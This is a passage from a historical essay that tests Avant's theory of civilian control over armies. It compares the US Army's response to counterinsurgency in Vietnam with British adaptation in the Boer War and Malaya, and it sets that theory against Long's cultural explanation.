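Kennedy's wider defence policy, flexible response, called for forces for every level of war so that the United States would not have to rely on nuclear weapons. Many members of Congress were happy to fund it, and Avant thinks their distrust of McNamara's methods gave the Army room to interpret the policy in its own way. The Army concentrated on stronger conventional forces, which were a large part of the policy, and treated counterinsurgency as an extra. In her review of Avant's book, Zisk described an Army able to "dance around" the president's plans.

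Some documentary evidence supports the argument. Since 1949 the law had allowed any member of the Joint Chiefs to take recommendations to Congress on his own initiative, provided he told the secretary of defense first. President Eisenhower called this legalised insubordination and tried to remove the provision in 1958, but Congress kept it. Before Kennedy's inauguration, a panel of Democratic defence experts proposed abolishing the separate service departments and creating a single chief of staff. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, argued strongly against the plan, and McNamara publicly promised no major reorganisation in the near future. Congress had therefore protected the services' independence before the first counterinsurgency order went out.

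McNamara got much of the control he wanted through the budget. He required the services to plan five years ahead and to get his approval for any major change. His staff grouped weapons by purpose, so that Navy missiles competed with Air Force missiles, and his civilian analysts expected officers to defend their requests with numbers. Congress continued to fund each service separately under the old budget categories, and its committees still dealt directly with each service.

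But there is little sign that congressional distrust held McNamara back in these early years. Stevenson describes members who were pleased to have a secretary with precise answers to their questions. Vinson predicted that McNamara would be the best secretary the country had ever had. Congress accepted most of his budgets, partly because he was asking for more money.

The main fight between Congress and McNamara in this period was over the B-70, a bomber he wanted to cut back. Congress added $400 million for it in 1961, and the administration refused to spend the money. The next year Vinson's committee approved $491 million and "directed" the administration to spend it. Kennedy took Vinson for a walk in the White House garden, the two exchanged letters, and the committee dropped the word "directed". Stevenson records nothing like the congressional attack on counterinsurgency that Long proposed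 to look for.

The generals may still have counted on Congress's protection without asking for it. The 1949 law and Vinson's defence of the services made this a reasonable expectation, and Kennedy, who had won a very close election, had reason to avoid a quarrel with the Army's friends in Congress. But the evidence for 1961 to 1964 that Congress protected the Army's neglect of counterinsurgency in particular is circumstantial, and Kennedy's weak use of money and appointments explains much of the Army's behaviour even without congressional protection.

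### The ground war

American combat units began arriving in March 1965, and the number of American military personnel in South Vietnam rose from 23,300 at the end of 1964 to 485,600 at the end of 1967. Their commander, General William Westmoreland, relied heavily on "search and destroy" operations, in which large units looked for enemy forces, fought them and moved on. Because these operations didn't hold territory, commanders measured progress mainly by counting enemy dead, and the counts became so unreliable that nobody in the chain of command believed them.

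General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he objected to attrition, body counts and search and destroy, according to HistoryNet. His objections did not stop him from later becoming the Army's chief of staff. William DePuy, who shared Westmoreland's approach, also rose. Conrad Crane (2002) recounts in *Avoiding Vietnam* that DePuy had urged Westmoreland to talk the Marines out of stationing small units in villages, and that in 1973 he took charge of all the Army's training and doctrine. His 1976 operations manual concentrated on war in Europe.

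Civilian leaders did not supervise the ground war closely. Stevenson finds that the administration and Congress paid more attention to the bombing of North Vietnam, while commanders in the South had much more freedom as long as they stayed under the troop ceilings. Some scholars argue that Johnson's civilian officials themselves chose to rely on firepower. Either way, Westmoreland had less civilian pressure to resist in 1966 than Decker had faced in 1962.

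Military leaders did appeal to Congress over the bombing of North Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit more targets, and Johnson and McNamara kept refusing some of them. In 1967 the Chiefs took their complaints to Mendel Rivers, Vinson's successor as chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and military leaders persuaded Senator John Stennis to hold hearings. His subcommittee heard the senior commanders and McNamara in closed session for eight days in August. Its report blamed civilians for overruling unanimous military advice.

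Johnson gave way before the hearings began. He approved at least 29 more targets in the month before them, and told McNamara he wanted to be able to say they had hit six of every seven targets the Chiefs requested. Within three months of the hearings, he had arranged McNamara's departure from the Pentagon.

The subcommittee hearings are the clearest case in the war of officers using Congress against the president, and they worked much as Avant would expect. The president even anticipated the pressure and acted first. But the dispute was about which targets to bomb in North Vietnam, and the subcommittee was not shielding the Army from an order to protect villages. The hearings show that generals could appeal to Congress and knew how to do it, which makes Avant's account of the ground war more believable but does not directly confirm it.

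### PROVN and the civilian deputy

The most thorough criticism of the ground war came from inside the Army. In 1965 General Harold Johnson, the new chief of staff, asked a group of officers to work out how the United States could pacify South Vietnam, which meant bringing villages under government control by protecting people from the guerrillas and giving them reasons to support the government. The group finished *A Program for the Pacification and Long-Term Development of South Vietnam*, known as PROVN, in March 1966. PROVN concluded that the war's crucial actions took place in villages, districts and provinces. It found the American effort badly coordinated and recommended that the ambassador direct all of it.

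Westmoreland's headquarters recommended treating PROVN as a conceptual document, which in practice meant studying it further. Neither the president nor McNamara ordered Westmoreland to adopt it. The Army's own chief of staff had supplied, in writing, the kind of internal dissent that Posen thought civilians could exploit. The administration mostly didn't exploit it, although no congressional committee was preventing it from doing so.

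To improve coordination, Johnson gave the civilian agencies a few months in late 1966 to run their side of pacification better under a single office. The results disappointed him, and in May 1967 he moved the whole programme into Westmoreland's command and put a civilian, Robert Komer, in charge of it as Westmoreland's deputy. Komer had been on Bundy's staff in 1961 and had drafted some of the proposals for coordinating Kennedy's programme. In his new organisation, Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS), some soldiers reported to civilians and some civilians to soldiers at every level down to the districts.

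Westmoreland readily accepted this change, and he had good reason to, since it put pacification under his headquarters and left his combat battalions alone. No general took the matter to Congress. At its peak in 1969, CORDS had about 7,600 American advisers, most of them soldiers, while the United States had more than 540,000 troops in Vietnam.

When Johnson gave a clear order about who would be in charge of pacification, the Army carried it out, which is evidence that it could not block whatever it disliked. The reorganisation also fits Avant's prediction that civilians under divided control get what they want late and with greater difficulty. Johnson got a serious pacification effort six years after Kennedy's first order, and he got it by building a new organisation beside the Army's combat units, which went on fighting much as before.

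### Did the Army really refuse to adapt?

Avant's case depends on a description of the Army that historians no longer agree on. The classic statement of it is Andrew Krepinevich's *The Army and Vietnam* (1986). Krepinevich, then an Army officer, argued that his service was committed to an "Army Concept" of preparing for conventional war and using heavy firepower to keep American casualties down. In his account, the Army made only cosmetic changes in response to Kennedy's pressure and then fought in Vietnam as it would have fought in Europe. Robert Cassidy takes a similar view in *Prophets or Praetorians?* (2003). He quotes an unnamed senior officer in Saigon who refused to let the Army's institutions and doctrine be destroyed "just to win this lousy war", though one officer's remark is weak evidence of what the Army as a whole thought.

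If Krepinevich is right, the Army resisted as Avant predicted, but not necessarily for the reason she gives. Krepinevich traces the resistance to beliefs the Army had held since long before Kennedy, and an army that believed so firmly in conventional war might have resisted a single civilian master too. Avant's explanation also requires that a president with no separate Congress to worry about would have broken the resistance by changing who got promoted. The record of promotions under Kennedy is consistent with that claim, but it is equally consistent with Kennedy being busy with Berlin and Cuba.

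Gregory Daddis, a historian and former Army officer, disputes the view that Westmoreland understood only big battles. According to William Allison's (2016) review of Daddis's book *Westmoreland's War*, Daddis argues that Westmoreland supported pacification, wanted to build up the South Vietnamese army, and saw that the Saigon government needed political legitimacy. In Daddis's account, part of Westmoreland's failure was that he never explained this strategy clearly to the public or to his own commanders. Allison considers this a valuable correction but is not fully persuaded, because what Westmoreland said and wrote "does not connect to what happened on the battlefield."

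Avant has to explain why Westmoreland wrote sensibly about pacification while his battalions pursued high body counts. With that gap between writing and practice, the army had not changed its doctrine very far. Career incentives could account for the gap, if battalion commanders knew that their superiors would judge them by enemy dead. Another possible explanation is military. Westmoreland faced large communist units that could overrun a lightly defended district, and he may have had too few troops both to fight them and to guard the villages. To choose between these explanations, a historian would want to know what happened to battalion commanders who neglected pacification, and to those who put it first.

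In his second book, Daddis also argues that search and destroy and the body count both survived after General Creighton Abrams replaced Westmoreland in 1968. Lewis Sorley had credited Abrams with turning to a better strategy of protecting the population, but the reviewers in a *Roundtable Review* of the book by Prados, Boylan and colleagues (2018) largely side with Daddis. If those practices did survive, Westmoreland's personality can't be the main explanation for how the Army fought, which supports both institutional theories like Avant's and cultural ones.

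A change of orders in 1969 supports the same conclusion. Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's secretary of defense and a former congressman, repeatedly made the Chiefs choose between money for Vietnam and money for new equipment. That August, over their objections, he removed the goal of defeating the enemy from the command's mission and gave priority to handing the fighting over to the South Vietnamese. A determined civilian could thus change the Army's strategy within months of taking office, though its methods in the field changed much less.

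Andrew Birtle's interpretation is the most damaging to Avant. He wrote the official history of the Army's counterinsurgency doctrine, the Center of Military History's *U.S. Army Counterinsurgency and Contingency Operations Doctrine, 1942-1976*. In a 2008 article on PROVN, he pointed out that Westmoreland's critics had quoted the study selectively. PROVN recommended that most American troops attack enemy bases and supply lines while the rest supported local security, which was close to what Westmoreland was already doing. On Birtle's account, Westmoreland took pacification seriously and divided the work sensibly, leaving much of it to the South Vietnamese.

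Other historians argue that the alternative may never have been possible. *Learning to Forget*, a book on American counterinsurgency from Vietnam to Iraq, describes their argument that pacifying the country with American troops would have taken far more than the 536,000 who eventually went. It also cites studies of single provinces, which found a resilient insurgency and an ineffective government that the Americans could not fix even when they tried hard. These findings are much more relevant to whether the United States could have won than to whether the Army changed when civilians asked it to.

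But if Birtle is right about the division of labour, the Army resisted much less after 1965 than Avant supposed, and her case would rest mostly on the years from 1961 to 1964. In those years Kennedy asked the Army to treat counterinsurgency as equal in importance to conventional war. The Army produced manuals and courses and appointed a general to coordinate them, but it continued to promote officers for commanding American troops.

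## How did the British Army adapt in South Africa and Malaya?

The British Army also entered its two wars with the wrong methods. When the Boer War began in October 1899, British infantry still advanced in close formation. The Boers, Dutch-speaking farmers who fought as mounted militia, waited behind cover with magazine rifles that could hit a man more than a thousand metres away. In one week that December, the British lost three battles, at Stormberg, Magersfontein and Colenso.

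General Sir Redvers Buller, who commanded in South Africa, saw that part of the problem was a shortage of mounted troops. Only about an eighth of his men had horses, while almost every Boer rode. According to McClary (1999), in *Learning the Hard Way, or Not At All*, Buller asked the War Office for 8,000 mounted irregulars, and it raised the number to 20,000. Within days of his defeat at Colenso, the cabinet also put Lord Roberts in command above him. McClary treats Buller as a scapegoat, because ministers took his advice while blaming him for the defeats. But Buller had also given them a reason to put Roberts above him by telling London after Colenso that he thought he should give up Ladysmith, the besieged town his army was trying to reach.

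Ministers thus supplied a new commander and more horsemen almost at once, much as Avant would expect of a cabinet with no rival for control of the army. But the general they were demoting had himself asked for the horsemen.

Roberts collected enough ox wagons and mule carts to move his army away from the railway, which the Boers had expected it to follow. He marched around their defences in February 1900 and held both Boer capitals by 5 June. By August his troops were scouting ahead, moving in small groups from cover to cover, and attacking while the artillery kept firing. In McClary's account, these changes came from the field, where private soldiers had started running for cover on their own while their officers still wanted them in ranks. Clegg (2023), in *The British Army, the Regimental Officer, and the South African War*, gives much of the credit to middle-ranking officers, whom Roberts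 later criticised before a Royal Commission for avoiding responsibility.

Roberts adapted much less well to the guerrilla war that followed. He was sure that the Boers would give up once he had taken their capitals, so he let about 6,000 of them retreat past his army of 34,000 with a wagon train 24 miles long. They got rid of the wagons and turned to raiding. Two days after Pretoria fell, the Boer commander Christiaan de Wet destroyed a supply depot on the railway and took 486 prisoners. Roberts still declared the war over that autumn and went home. The government began withdrawing troops and recalled the agents who had been buying horses for the army.

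The cabinet had won the October 1900 general election on the strength of this supposed victory. It made Roberts an earl and commander-in-chief of the whole army, and Parliament later voted him £100,000. A single civilian authority can reward generals generously, but because ministers depended on Roberts to tell them how the war was going, they rewarded him for a victory he had not yet won.

### Who wanted the farms burned?

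Roberts started the farm burning. In June 1900 he announced that his troops would burn farms near any place where the Boers cut the railway or telegraph. His successor, Lord Kitchener, made it much more systematic. Kitchener sent mounted columns after the guerrillas and judged them by their weekly "bag" of Boers killed, wounded or captured. He stripped the countryside of crops, livestock and people to deny the guerrillas food and information. In a December 1900 memorandum he told his generals that the most effective way to wear the guerrillas down would be to remove everyone from the districts they kept returning to.

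He also protected the railways with blockhouses, small forts that each held about six men. The army later built lines of blockhouses across open country and used its columns to drive the Boers against them. By the end of the war it had built about 8,000 along roughly 3,700 miles. From mid-1901 it also secured towns and gradually extended the area where normal life could resume, according to Jones (2024) in *The British Army and the Lessons of the Boer War*.

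That last change was close to what Sir Alfred Milner wanted. Milner was the high commissioner, Britain's senior civilian in South Africa, and he expected to govern the country after the war. He disliked Kitchener's long sweeps and preferred to secure one district at a time. By late 1901 he was urging London to replace Kitchener, but the cabinet kept him.

In early 1901 Kitchener negotiated peace terms with the Boer general Louis Botha and wanted to offer an amnesty to British subjects in the Cape who had joined the Boers. Milner objected, the cabinet sided with him, and the talks failed. Kitchener was furious, but he went back to fighting the war on the cabinet's terms.

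Ministers therefore controlled the war's aims more closely than its methods. They wanted the republics to lose their independence, and soon, because the war was costing more than a million pounds a week. They didn't design the farm burning, but they knew about it and defended it. If they had ordered Kitchener to stop, he would have had no obvious way to resist.

London's control of the army was less unified than the phrase "unified principal" suggests. Politicians and army leaders argued for decades over who ran the army. According to LeClair's *The British Military Revolution of the 19th Century*, the argument ended only when reforms in 1904 put the army under the secretary of state for war. But Milner and Kitchener had no voters of their own, and the cabinet could decide between them when they disagreed, which is all the unity Avant's theory requires.

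### The camps

The army's burning of farms left families homeless. It had opened camps in 1900, partly to protect Boers who had surrendered, and Kitchener's clearances soon filled them with women and children. According to The Spectator (1901), St John Brodrick, the secretary of state for war, told the Commons in June 1901 that the army had to feed 63,000 people in the camps as well as 250,000 soldiers, using single-track railways. The army put Black Africans from the cleared districts in separate camps with worse food and shelter.

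Soldiers had planned the first camps by army standards. An army in the field allowed one tent for every sixteen men, but it didn't stay in one place for long. A committee of women sent by the government to inspect the camps found that a tent should hold no more than five people when families had to live in it for months. Military doctors probably advised on the first rations too. For about a month in early 1901, the official ration for families whose men were still fighting included no meat, though many camp superintendents refused to apply the rule.

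Measles spread through the crowded tents, followed by pneumonia. *A tool for modernisation* (van Heyningen, 2010) attributes 42 to 43 percent of deaths in the Transvaal camps to measles alone. The worst month in the white camps was October 1901, when people at Brandfort were dying at an annual rate of 1,166 per thousand. At that rate, deaths over a year would exceed the camp's whole population.

The traditional total for Boer camp deaths is 27,927, which van Heyningen considers inaccurate. For the Black camps, she gives 14,154 known deaths and thinks the true number may be at least 20,000, because most of the records were destroyed. Jones puts the combined total above 50,000. Even the lower figures add up to about 42,000, nearly twice the 22,000 soldiers the British Army lost. Most of the Boer dead were children. In the Commons debate of March 1902 recorded in Hansard's *South African War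 Concentration Camps*, a Liberal member counted 14,284 children and 2,484 adults who had died by the end of January.

Ministers learned of the disaster slowly. In April 1901 an MP asked Brodrick about reports that the food at the Johannesburg camp was unfit to eat. Brodrick admitted there had been complaints but replied that the soldiers got the same food (Hansard, 1901). Emily Hobhouse, who had toured several camps for a relief fund, returned to Britain in May and described what she had seen to politicians and the press. On 14 June the Liberal leader, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, accused the government of fighting by "methods of barbarism", and three days later David Lloyd George forced a debate in the Commons.

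That day members asked Brodrick whether his death figures included the Black camps, and he could say only that his "impression" was that they did, according to Hansard (1901). When another member asked for regular returns later that week, Brodrick said he would ask Kitchener for what information he could give. Brodrick, the minister in charge of the army, relied for the camps' death figures on Kitchener, the general who had filled them.

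The government's majority defeated Lloyd George's motion. The opposition could embarrass ministers, but it had no committee that could summon Kitchener or withhold his funding. In July the government appointed the committee of women, led by the suffrage campaigner Millicent Fawcett. Hobhouse later wrote to Brodrick, in a letter that a member read to the Commons, that 576 children had died in the month it took to choose the committee and another 1,124 in the month it spent preparing and travelling. She counted 1,545 more deaths in the third month, much of which the committee spent on a long journey and in some of the healthier camps.

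Transferring the camps to civilians was probably not the remedy that histories often describe. Civil administrations took over the camps from the army in February and March 1901, but deaths kept rising for about seven months. Van Heyningen finds that the new administrators were at first mainly concerned with saving money. The larger change came in November, when the Colonial Office formally took charge from London and its secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, told Milner to spare no expense. Milner recruited perhaps 50 doctors and more than 100 nurses from Britain. The camps got better rations, boiled water and proper latrines. By January 1902 the death rate among children was still terrible, but it had fallen to about 250 per thousand a year.

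Chamberlain told the Commons that he deserved no praise for the improvement, because the measles had run its course. He was defending Brodrick, and it suited the government to blame an epidemic that nobody could have stopped, but he was probably partly right. Fewer people were also arriving in the camps, because in December Kitchener had told his columns to stop bringing families in. This relieved the camps and left the guerrillas to look after their own wives and children.

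By Avant's standard, the army was responsive throughout. It pursued the cabinet's aims and handed over the camps when ministers wanted civilians to run them. But tens of thousands of people died under a policy that no part of the government was trying to stop. This case strongly supports the earlier objection that a second overseer would catch more. Much of what the cabinet learned came from a private citizen funded by a charity, and a legislature outside the cabinet's control might have demanded the figures months earlier.

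### Did officers change because they feared dismissal?

British officers in South Africa had good reason to fear dismissal. Jones reports that the army dismissed more officers in three years than in the previous fifty. Superiors sent dismissed officers to Stellenbosch, a town near Cape Town, and "to be Stellenbosched" became slang for losing one's job.

This looks like a strong case of Avant's mechanism, but it seems to have made the army fight worse. Senior commanders, stung by press criticism, punished young officers for local setbacks that were often not their fault. The officers who remained learned to avoid risk, and Jones considers this the root cause of many British defeats and missed opportunities in the guerrilla war. Avant expects such caution when civilian leaders are divided, but these officers had a single line of authority above them. They became cautious because their superiors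 judged them by results that depended heavily on luck. Under Dixit's model, incentives should be weaker in that situation, but Kitchener's army made them stronger.

A later dismissal supports Avant better. In October 1901 Buller, by then back in England and still popular, publicly answered a newspaper attack on his conduct of the war. Brodrick and Roberts demanded his resignation, and when he refused, they removed him from his command and put him on half pay. The authorities refused him a court martial and an appeal to the King. Crowds sympathised, and his admirers later put up a statue of him in Exeter, but the government survived without much trouble, whereas Truman suffered considerably more political damage for dismissing MacArthur.

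The cabinet chose the commanders, sent the men and horses, and settled the peace terms, but Roberts, Kitchener and their subordinates worked out most of the new methods themselves. McClary even concludes that the army failed to adapt effectively, because it had nobody apart from the commander-in-chief who could tell when the strategy was wrong. His test, whether changes came in time to win quickly, is stricter than Avant's, but his evidence suggests that a great deal depended on who the general was.

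Avant answers that political institutions shape an army over many years, so officers may be ready to adapt before any minister tells them to. On that view, learning in the field is partly a product of unified government. But the army Jones describes had gone to war with a tradition of strict obedience, in which nobody expected junior officers to make decisions. If decades of cabinet control had made this army flexible, there was little sign of it before Black Week. South Africa better supports the more modest claim that once British commanders wanted to change, nothing in the political system helped other officers to stop them.

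### Malaya before Templer

The Malayan Emergency began in June 1948, after communist guerrillas killed three European planters and the colonial government took emergency powers. The guerrillas were mostly ethnic Chinese. They lived in the jungle and got food, money and information from Chinese squatters, perhaps half a million people who farmed along its edge without legal title.

For almost two years the army did badly. It sent large forces to sweep the jungle, and the guerrillas usually heard them coming and left. Soldiers and police also treated the squatters as enemies. In December 1948 a Scots Guards patrol shot dead 24 unarmed villagers at Batang Kali, and the authorities said the men had been trying to escape.

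The historian Huw Bennett argues in *A Very Salutary Effect* (2009) that the violence of these early months was more than indiscipline. In his account, commanders and officials meant to frighten the Chinese population into submission, and accepted mass arrests, the burning of homes and the shooting of people who ran away as ways to do it. If he is right, the army was not defying the civilians on the spot, who wanted order restored and had approved much of the coercion. These years are therefore weak evidence of whether the army would resist an unwelcome demand.

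The high commissioner, Sir Henry Gurney, was the first to press for a better approach. Early in 1950 he asked London for one officer to direct operations against the guerrillas, and Clement Attlee's Labour government sent Sir Harold Briggs, a retired lieutenant general. The Briggs Plan, which began that June, aimed to cut the guerrillas off from the squatters by moving the squatters into new villages with fences and police posts and controlling the food that went in and out. Committees in each state and district brought together the local administrator, police chief and army commander so that they planned from the same information. Most battalions would stay in one area and send out small patrols instead of chasing guerrillas across the country.

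In Malaya, the British forcibly resettled more than 400,000 Chinese villagers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Coming of Counterinsurgency* (2013). The authorities also regrouped roughly 600,000 plantation and mine workers to make them easier to guard. The army's force there grew from about ten infantry battalions in 1948 to more than twenty in 1952. At the peak, about 40,000 troops and more than 60,000 police were fighting about 8,000 guerrillas, while a part-time Home Guard of well over 200,000 protected the villages.

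Briggs could coordinate the army and the police but could not command them, and their chiefs could appeal against his decisions to their own superiors. This was a small version of the problem Avant finds in Washington, although everyone involved in Malaya ultimately worked for the same cabinet.

### The cabinet steps in

In 1951 the guerrillas killed about 500 soldiers and police, more than in any other year of the war. On 6 October they ambushed Gurney's car and killed him. Winston Churchill's Conservatives won a general election less than three weeks later, and the new colonial secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, flew to Malaya in December. He decided that one man should hold all civil and military power, and he brought in a new police commissioner from London.

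He and Churchill chose General Sir Gerald Templer, who arrived in February 1952 as both high commissioner and director of operations. Templer could give orders to administrators, police and soldiers, so none of them could use a separate chain of command as an excuse. He is famous for saying that the answer lay in the hearts and minds of the people, but he could also be very harsh. After guerrillas killed twelve men near the town of Tanjong Malim in March, he confined its people to their homes for 22 hours a day and cut their rice ration. He later eased the punishment when some of them gave information.

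Lyttelton's intervention is the clearest case of unified control in either British war. Within about three months of an election, the minister had identified the divided command, abolished it and appointed one person to run everything, without needing agreement from anyone outside the government. Lyndon Johnson did not put pacification in Vietnam under one headquarters until 1967, and even then he left the South Vietnamese government outside it.

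But Lyttelton mostly changed the police and the civil government, and Avant's theory is about the army. The army had already been learning for some time. In 1948 it opened a jungle warfare school in Johor, where instructors taught incoming units what earlier ones had found out, and in 1952 Templer had these methods collected in a pocket-sized manual. Officers could have done all this without fearing the cabinet. To show that they changed because they feared dismissal, Avant would need examples of army commanders who lost their posts for clinging to large sweeps, but the best-known removals of 1951 and 1952 were of policemen and officials.

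The evidence on career rewards fits her theory somewhat better. Templer became the professional head of the army in 1955 and later a field marshal, so ambitious officers could see that success in Malaya didn't hurt a career. American captains who advised Vietnamese battalions had no such assurance. But Templer was already a rising general before he went to Malaya, and one man's promotion doesn't show what majors and colonels expected.

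The historian Karl Hack doubts that Templer's arrival was the turning point. He argues that resettlement and food control had begun to break the insurgency by late 1951 and early 1952, before Templer's changes could have had much effect. Most of the squatters had already moved. In October 1951 the communist leaders had told their followers to attack fewer civilians and put more effort into political work and supplies, which suggests that Briggs's plan was hurting them. Other historians credit Templer with restoring confidence and getting the committees to work as Briggs had intended.

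Hack's dates are less damaging to Avant's argument than they first appear. A Labour cabinet had sent Briggs and supported his plan, so civilian leaders were behind the change whichever general deserves the credit. The dates do undermine the more dramatic account, in which ministers transformed the army by dismissing those who had failed and appointing Templer.

### Was the British Army really a quick learner?

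David French challenges the army's reputation more broadly in *The British Way in Counter-Insurgency, 1945–1967* (2011), arguing that the British relied on coercion in their colonial wars far more than on winning people over and were poor at passing lessons from one campaign to the next. The record in Malaya supports him on coercion. The authorities held about 34,000 people without trial for more than four weeks and deported more than 10,000, many of them to China.

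The British Army spent two years on sweeps and reprisals in Malaya, so it did not adapt easily. This weakens Avant's description of the outcome in the comparison with Vietnam. It also weakens one of the main rival explanations, that generations of colonial policing had already taught the army how to fight guerrillas. If that experience had prepared it, the army should not have needed to learn so much again in 1948.

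The British were still faster than the Americans once civilians asked for something specific. Gurney asked for a director of operations early in 1950, and Briggs's plan was under way by June. Kennedy asked for a major shift toward counterinsurgency in 1961, and the Army's promotion system had barely changed four years later. However, this comparison makes the British look more responsive than they were, because Briggs asked the army for much less than Kennedy did. The British Army could change the tactics of battalions patrolling districts in Malaya and still prepare its divisions in Germany for a Soviet attack, whereas Kennedy's request covered the whole US Army.

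### Britain governed Malaya

The most obvious objection to comparing Malaya with Vietnam is that Britain ruled Malaya. The British high commissioner could pass emergency regulations, move villages, issue identity cards, deport people and offer land or citizenship. South Vietnam was a separate state, and its government could and often did ignore American advice on all these matters. During South Vietnam's own resettlement program, the Strategic Hamlets of 1961 to 1963, an American general could not dismiss a province chief who ran it badly.

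Malaya's guerrillas were also weaker. They came mainly from one ethnic minority and got little outside help, while North Vietnam directed and supplied the war in the South. These differences explain much of why Britain won. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Considering the Soul of Armies* (2017) quotes Long's judgement that success "has much more to do with local conditions" than with doctrine and operations. Long's cases included the British campaign in Kenya.

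Avant can set aside the question of who won, but colonial rule also made it easier for the army to change. The administration and police did most of the political work, so the soldiers could concentrate on patrols and ambushes. The high commissioner, a civilian superior, lived in the country, read the police reports and could see for himself what the army was doing. The American ambassador in Saigon governed nothing there and had much less control over the American general. A country with a divided government could get the same advantages by ruling the place where its army was fighting.

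Colonial rule can't explain all of Britain's adaptation, because the army in South Africa changed its tactics before Milner had a working civil administration in the Boer republics. Britain didn't govern the republics when the war began, and for months after it annexed them in 1900, its authority extended little further than its troops. South Africa is only a partial test, though, because the army there could treat civilians as it liked without asking an allied government, which the US Army in Vietnam could not always do.

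The Philippines are a better test. The United States took the islands from Spain in 1898 and fought Filipino guerrillas there at almost the same time as Britain was fighting the Boers. The US Army spread out among hundreds of small garrisons, built up networks of informers, and in the province of Batangas forced civilians into guarded zones in the winter of 1901–02. It made these changes under a president and a separately elected Congress, in a country that the United States governed. This counts against the simplest version of Avant's theory and fits the colonial explanation well. However, Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress throughout, so the army had no deep split between president and Congress to exploit. A Senate committee took testimony in 1902 about the army's torture of prisoners and its treatment of civilians, but by then most of the guerrillas had surrendered.

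## Did political institutions cause the difference, or something else?

Many soldiers and historians attribute the contrast between Malaya and Vietnam to army culture, the beliefs officers share about what war is and how to fight it. John Nagl, an American officer, wrote the best-known version of this argument, *Learning to Eat Soup with a Knife*, which compares the same two campaigns. He argues that small colonial wars had made the British Army good at learning from its mistakes. He largely agrees with Krepinevich about the US Army.

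Arguments about culture easily become circular. If a historian infers an army's preference for firepower from the way it fought, that preference can't then explain why it fought that way. Long tries to avoid this by looking for each service's beliefs in its schools, decades before the wars he wants to explain. He argues that a military organisation takes its ideas from its "first war", the experience that shaped it while it was becoming a profession, and then teaches them to later generations of officers.

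The US Army's formative experience was the Civil War, a war of mass armies and great destruction. The British Army became a profession after the Crimean War and the Indian rebellion of 1857, and came to expect small expeditions and imperial policing as a result. The US Marines became a profession while they were fighting the "banana wars", a string of interventions in the Caribbean and Central America, and preparing to seize bases for the Navy.

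Long expects culture to have the most influence on how a service fights when officers can't easily tell what is going on, as in a guerrilla war, and the least when a uniformed enemy division attacks.

### Long's comparison

Long studied the two American services in Vietnam, the British Army in Kenya, and all three in Iraq. He left out Malaya because other scholars had covered it thoroughly and because he thought it was an easy case. He tested four explanations of how armies fight guerrillas, each of which predicts which services should come to fight alike. He treated Avant's theory as a variant of the explanation based on civilian intervention.

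| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Armies respond sensibly to the enemy they face | All services come to fight alike |
| Civilians push armies to change (Posen) | Services under one government come to fight alike |
| Civilians push, but institutions decide whether it works (Avant) | British services come to fight alike, and American services drift apart as officers play the branches off |
| Services want money, autonomy and prestige | Services fight alike wherever the same methods bring those rewards |
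| Culture | Services with similar "first wars" fight alike under any government |

He concluded that culture best explained the difference. The US Army in Vietnam mostly used large units and heavy firepower and worked little with anyone else. The Marines mostly used small units, limited their firepower near civilians and worked closely with local militia. The Marines served the same president and Congress as the Army, yet they fought much as the British did in Kenya.

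### One province, two services

Long's best evidence comes from Quang Ngai, a coastal province where guerrillas controlled most of the villages. The Marines were the main American force there until April 1967, when they moved north to face North Vietnamese regulars and the Army took over. The terrain and the guerrillas stayed the same, so he treats the handover as a natural experiment.

From February 1966 to March 1967, Marine battalions in Quang Ngai carried out nearly 17,000 patrols, ambushes and other small actions, but only 17 large operations, which lasted three or four days on average. In some villages, a squad of Marines lived with a platoon of local militia, forming a Combined Action Platoon.

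The Army's first operation in Quang Ngai, Malheur, began in May 1967 and lasted 29 days. Artillery records for 19 of those days show 23,368 rounds. On 5 June the guns fired 954 rounds although no American unit had met the enemy. A reporter who visited an artillery unit in the area that August found that 88 percent of its fire missions were "harassment and interdiction", which meant shelling places where guerrillas might be. Between mid-June and the end of August, an American official counted 31,888 new refugees in the province. The Marines had reported 117,000 in all five northern provinces for all of 1966.

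Long also compares two villages about 20 kilometres apart. Marines moved into Binh Nghia in mid-1966 and trained its militia, and within about a year the guerrillas had stopped contesting the village. The American troops in Son My were mainly from the Army. In March 1968 soldiers of the Americal Division killed about 500 people there in the My Lai massacre. Long doesn't present the massacre as typical, but he notes that the Army had been destroying villages in the province for almost a year, and thinks it would probably have destroyed Son My even without the massacre.

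The comparison between the Army and the Marines is imperfect. The Army took over a province where the Marines had been fighting for more than a year, and its time there included the communists' Tet Offensive of early 1968. The Marines had also used heavy bombardment early in 1967 against guerrillas in concrete bunkers. Counting operations makes a service that sends out four-man patrols look better. But none of this explains why the Army fired 954 rounds on a day when it found no enemy.

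### Does the gap count against Avant?

At one point Long suggests that the gap between the Army and the Marines counts against Avant's theory, because civilians had the same chance to influence both services and should have brought them closer together. But this contradicts his own reading of the theory, which predicts such a gap if officers were playing the president and Congress off against each other.

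Long finds no sign that they did so over counterinsurgency. Democrats controlled the White House and Congress for most of the period, and the chairmen of the armed services committees supported Kennedy and Johnson. Congress's main complaint was that the war should be shorter and the bombing of the North heavier. Long also quotes Avant's concession that "Congress seems to have had little active role in the story."

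Party control is a weak objection to Avant's theory, because John Stennis, whose hearings on the bombing worried Johnson, was also a Democrat. Avant's own concession is more damaging, because her argument then depends on how Army officers expected Congress to respond if they needed help.

The Marines resembled the British even though they served divided principals and the British served a unified one. This is weaker evidence against her theory than it seems, because the theory is about whether an army changes when civilians ask it to, and the Marines had little to change since they started close to what Kennedy wanted. In the earlier example with positions on a line, a force whose own preference lies between those of the president and Congress gets what it wants.

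The Marines also kept to their methods when civilians grew impatient. Senior Marines, including their commandant, had to defend the slow work in the villages against officials such as Paul Nitze, the secretary of the Navy. This suggests they fought as they did out of conviction.

That defence preserves the theory's logic but leaves the theory explaining less, because the biggest difference between two American services then came from the beliefs each brought to Vietnam, which the theory takes as given. If beliefs mattered that much among the Americans, the British Army may also have adapted because it already liked this kind of war, and the cabinet may have had little to do with it.

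### Kenya and Malaya

In Kenya, the British Army fought guerrillas with little direction from London. The governor declared an emergency in October 1952 in response to the Mau Mau rising, a revolt against colonial rule mainly among the Kikuyu people. For about eight months the army left most of the work to the police, armed white settlers and a loyalist Home Guard. Settlers serving as police auxiliaries committed so many abuses that they drove more Kikuyu towards the rebels.

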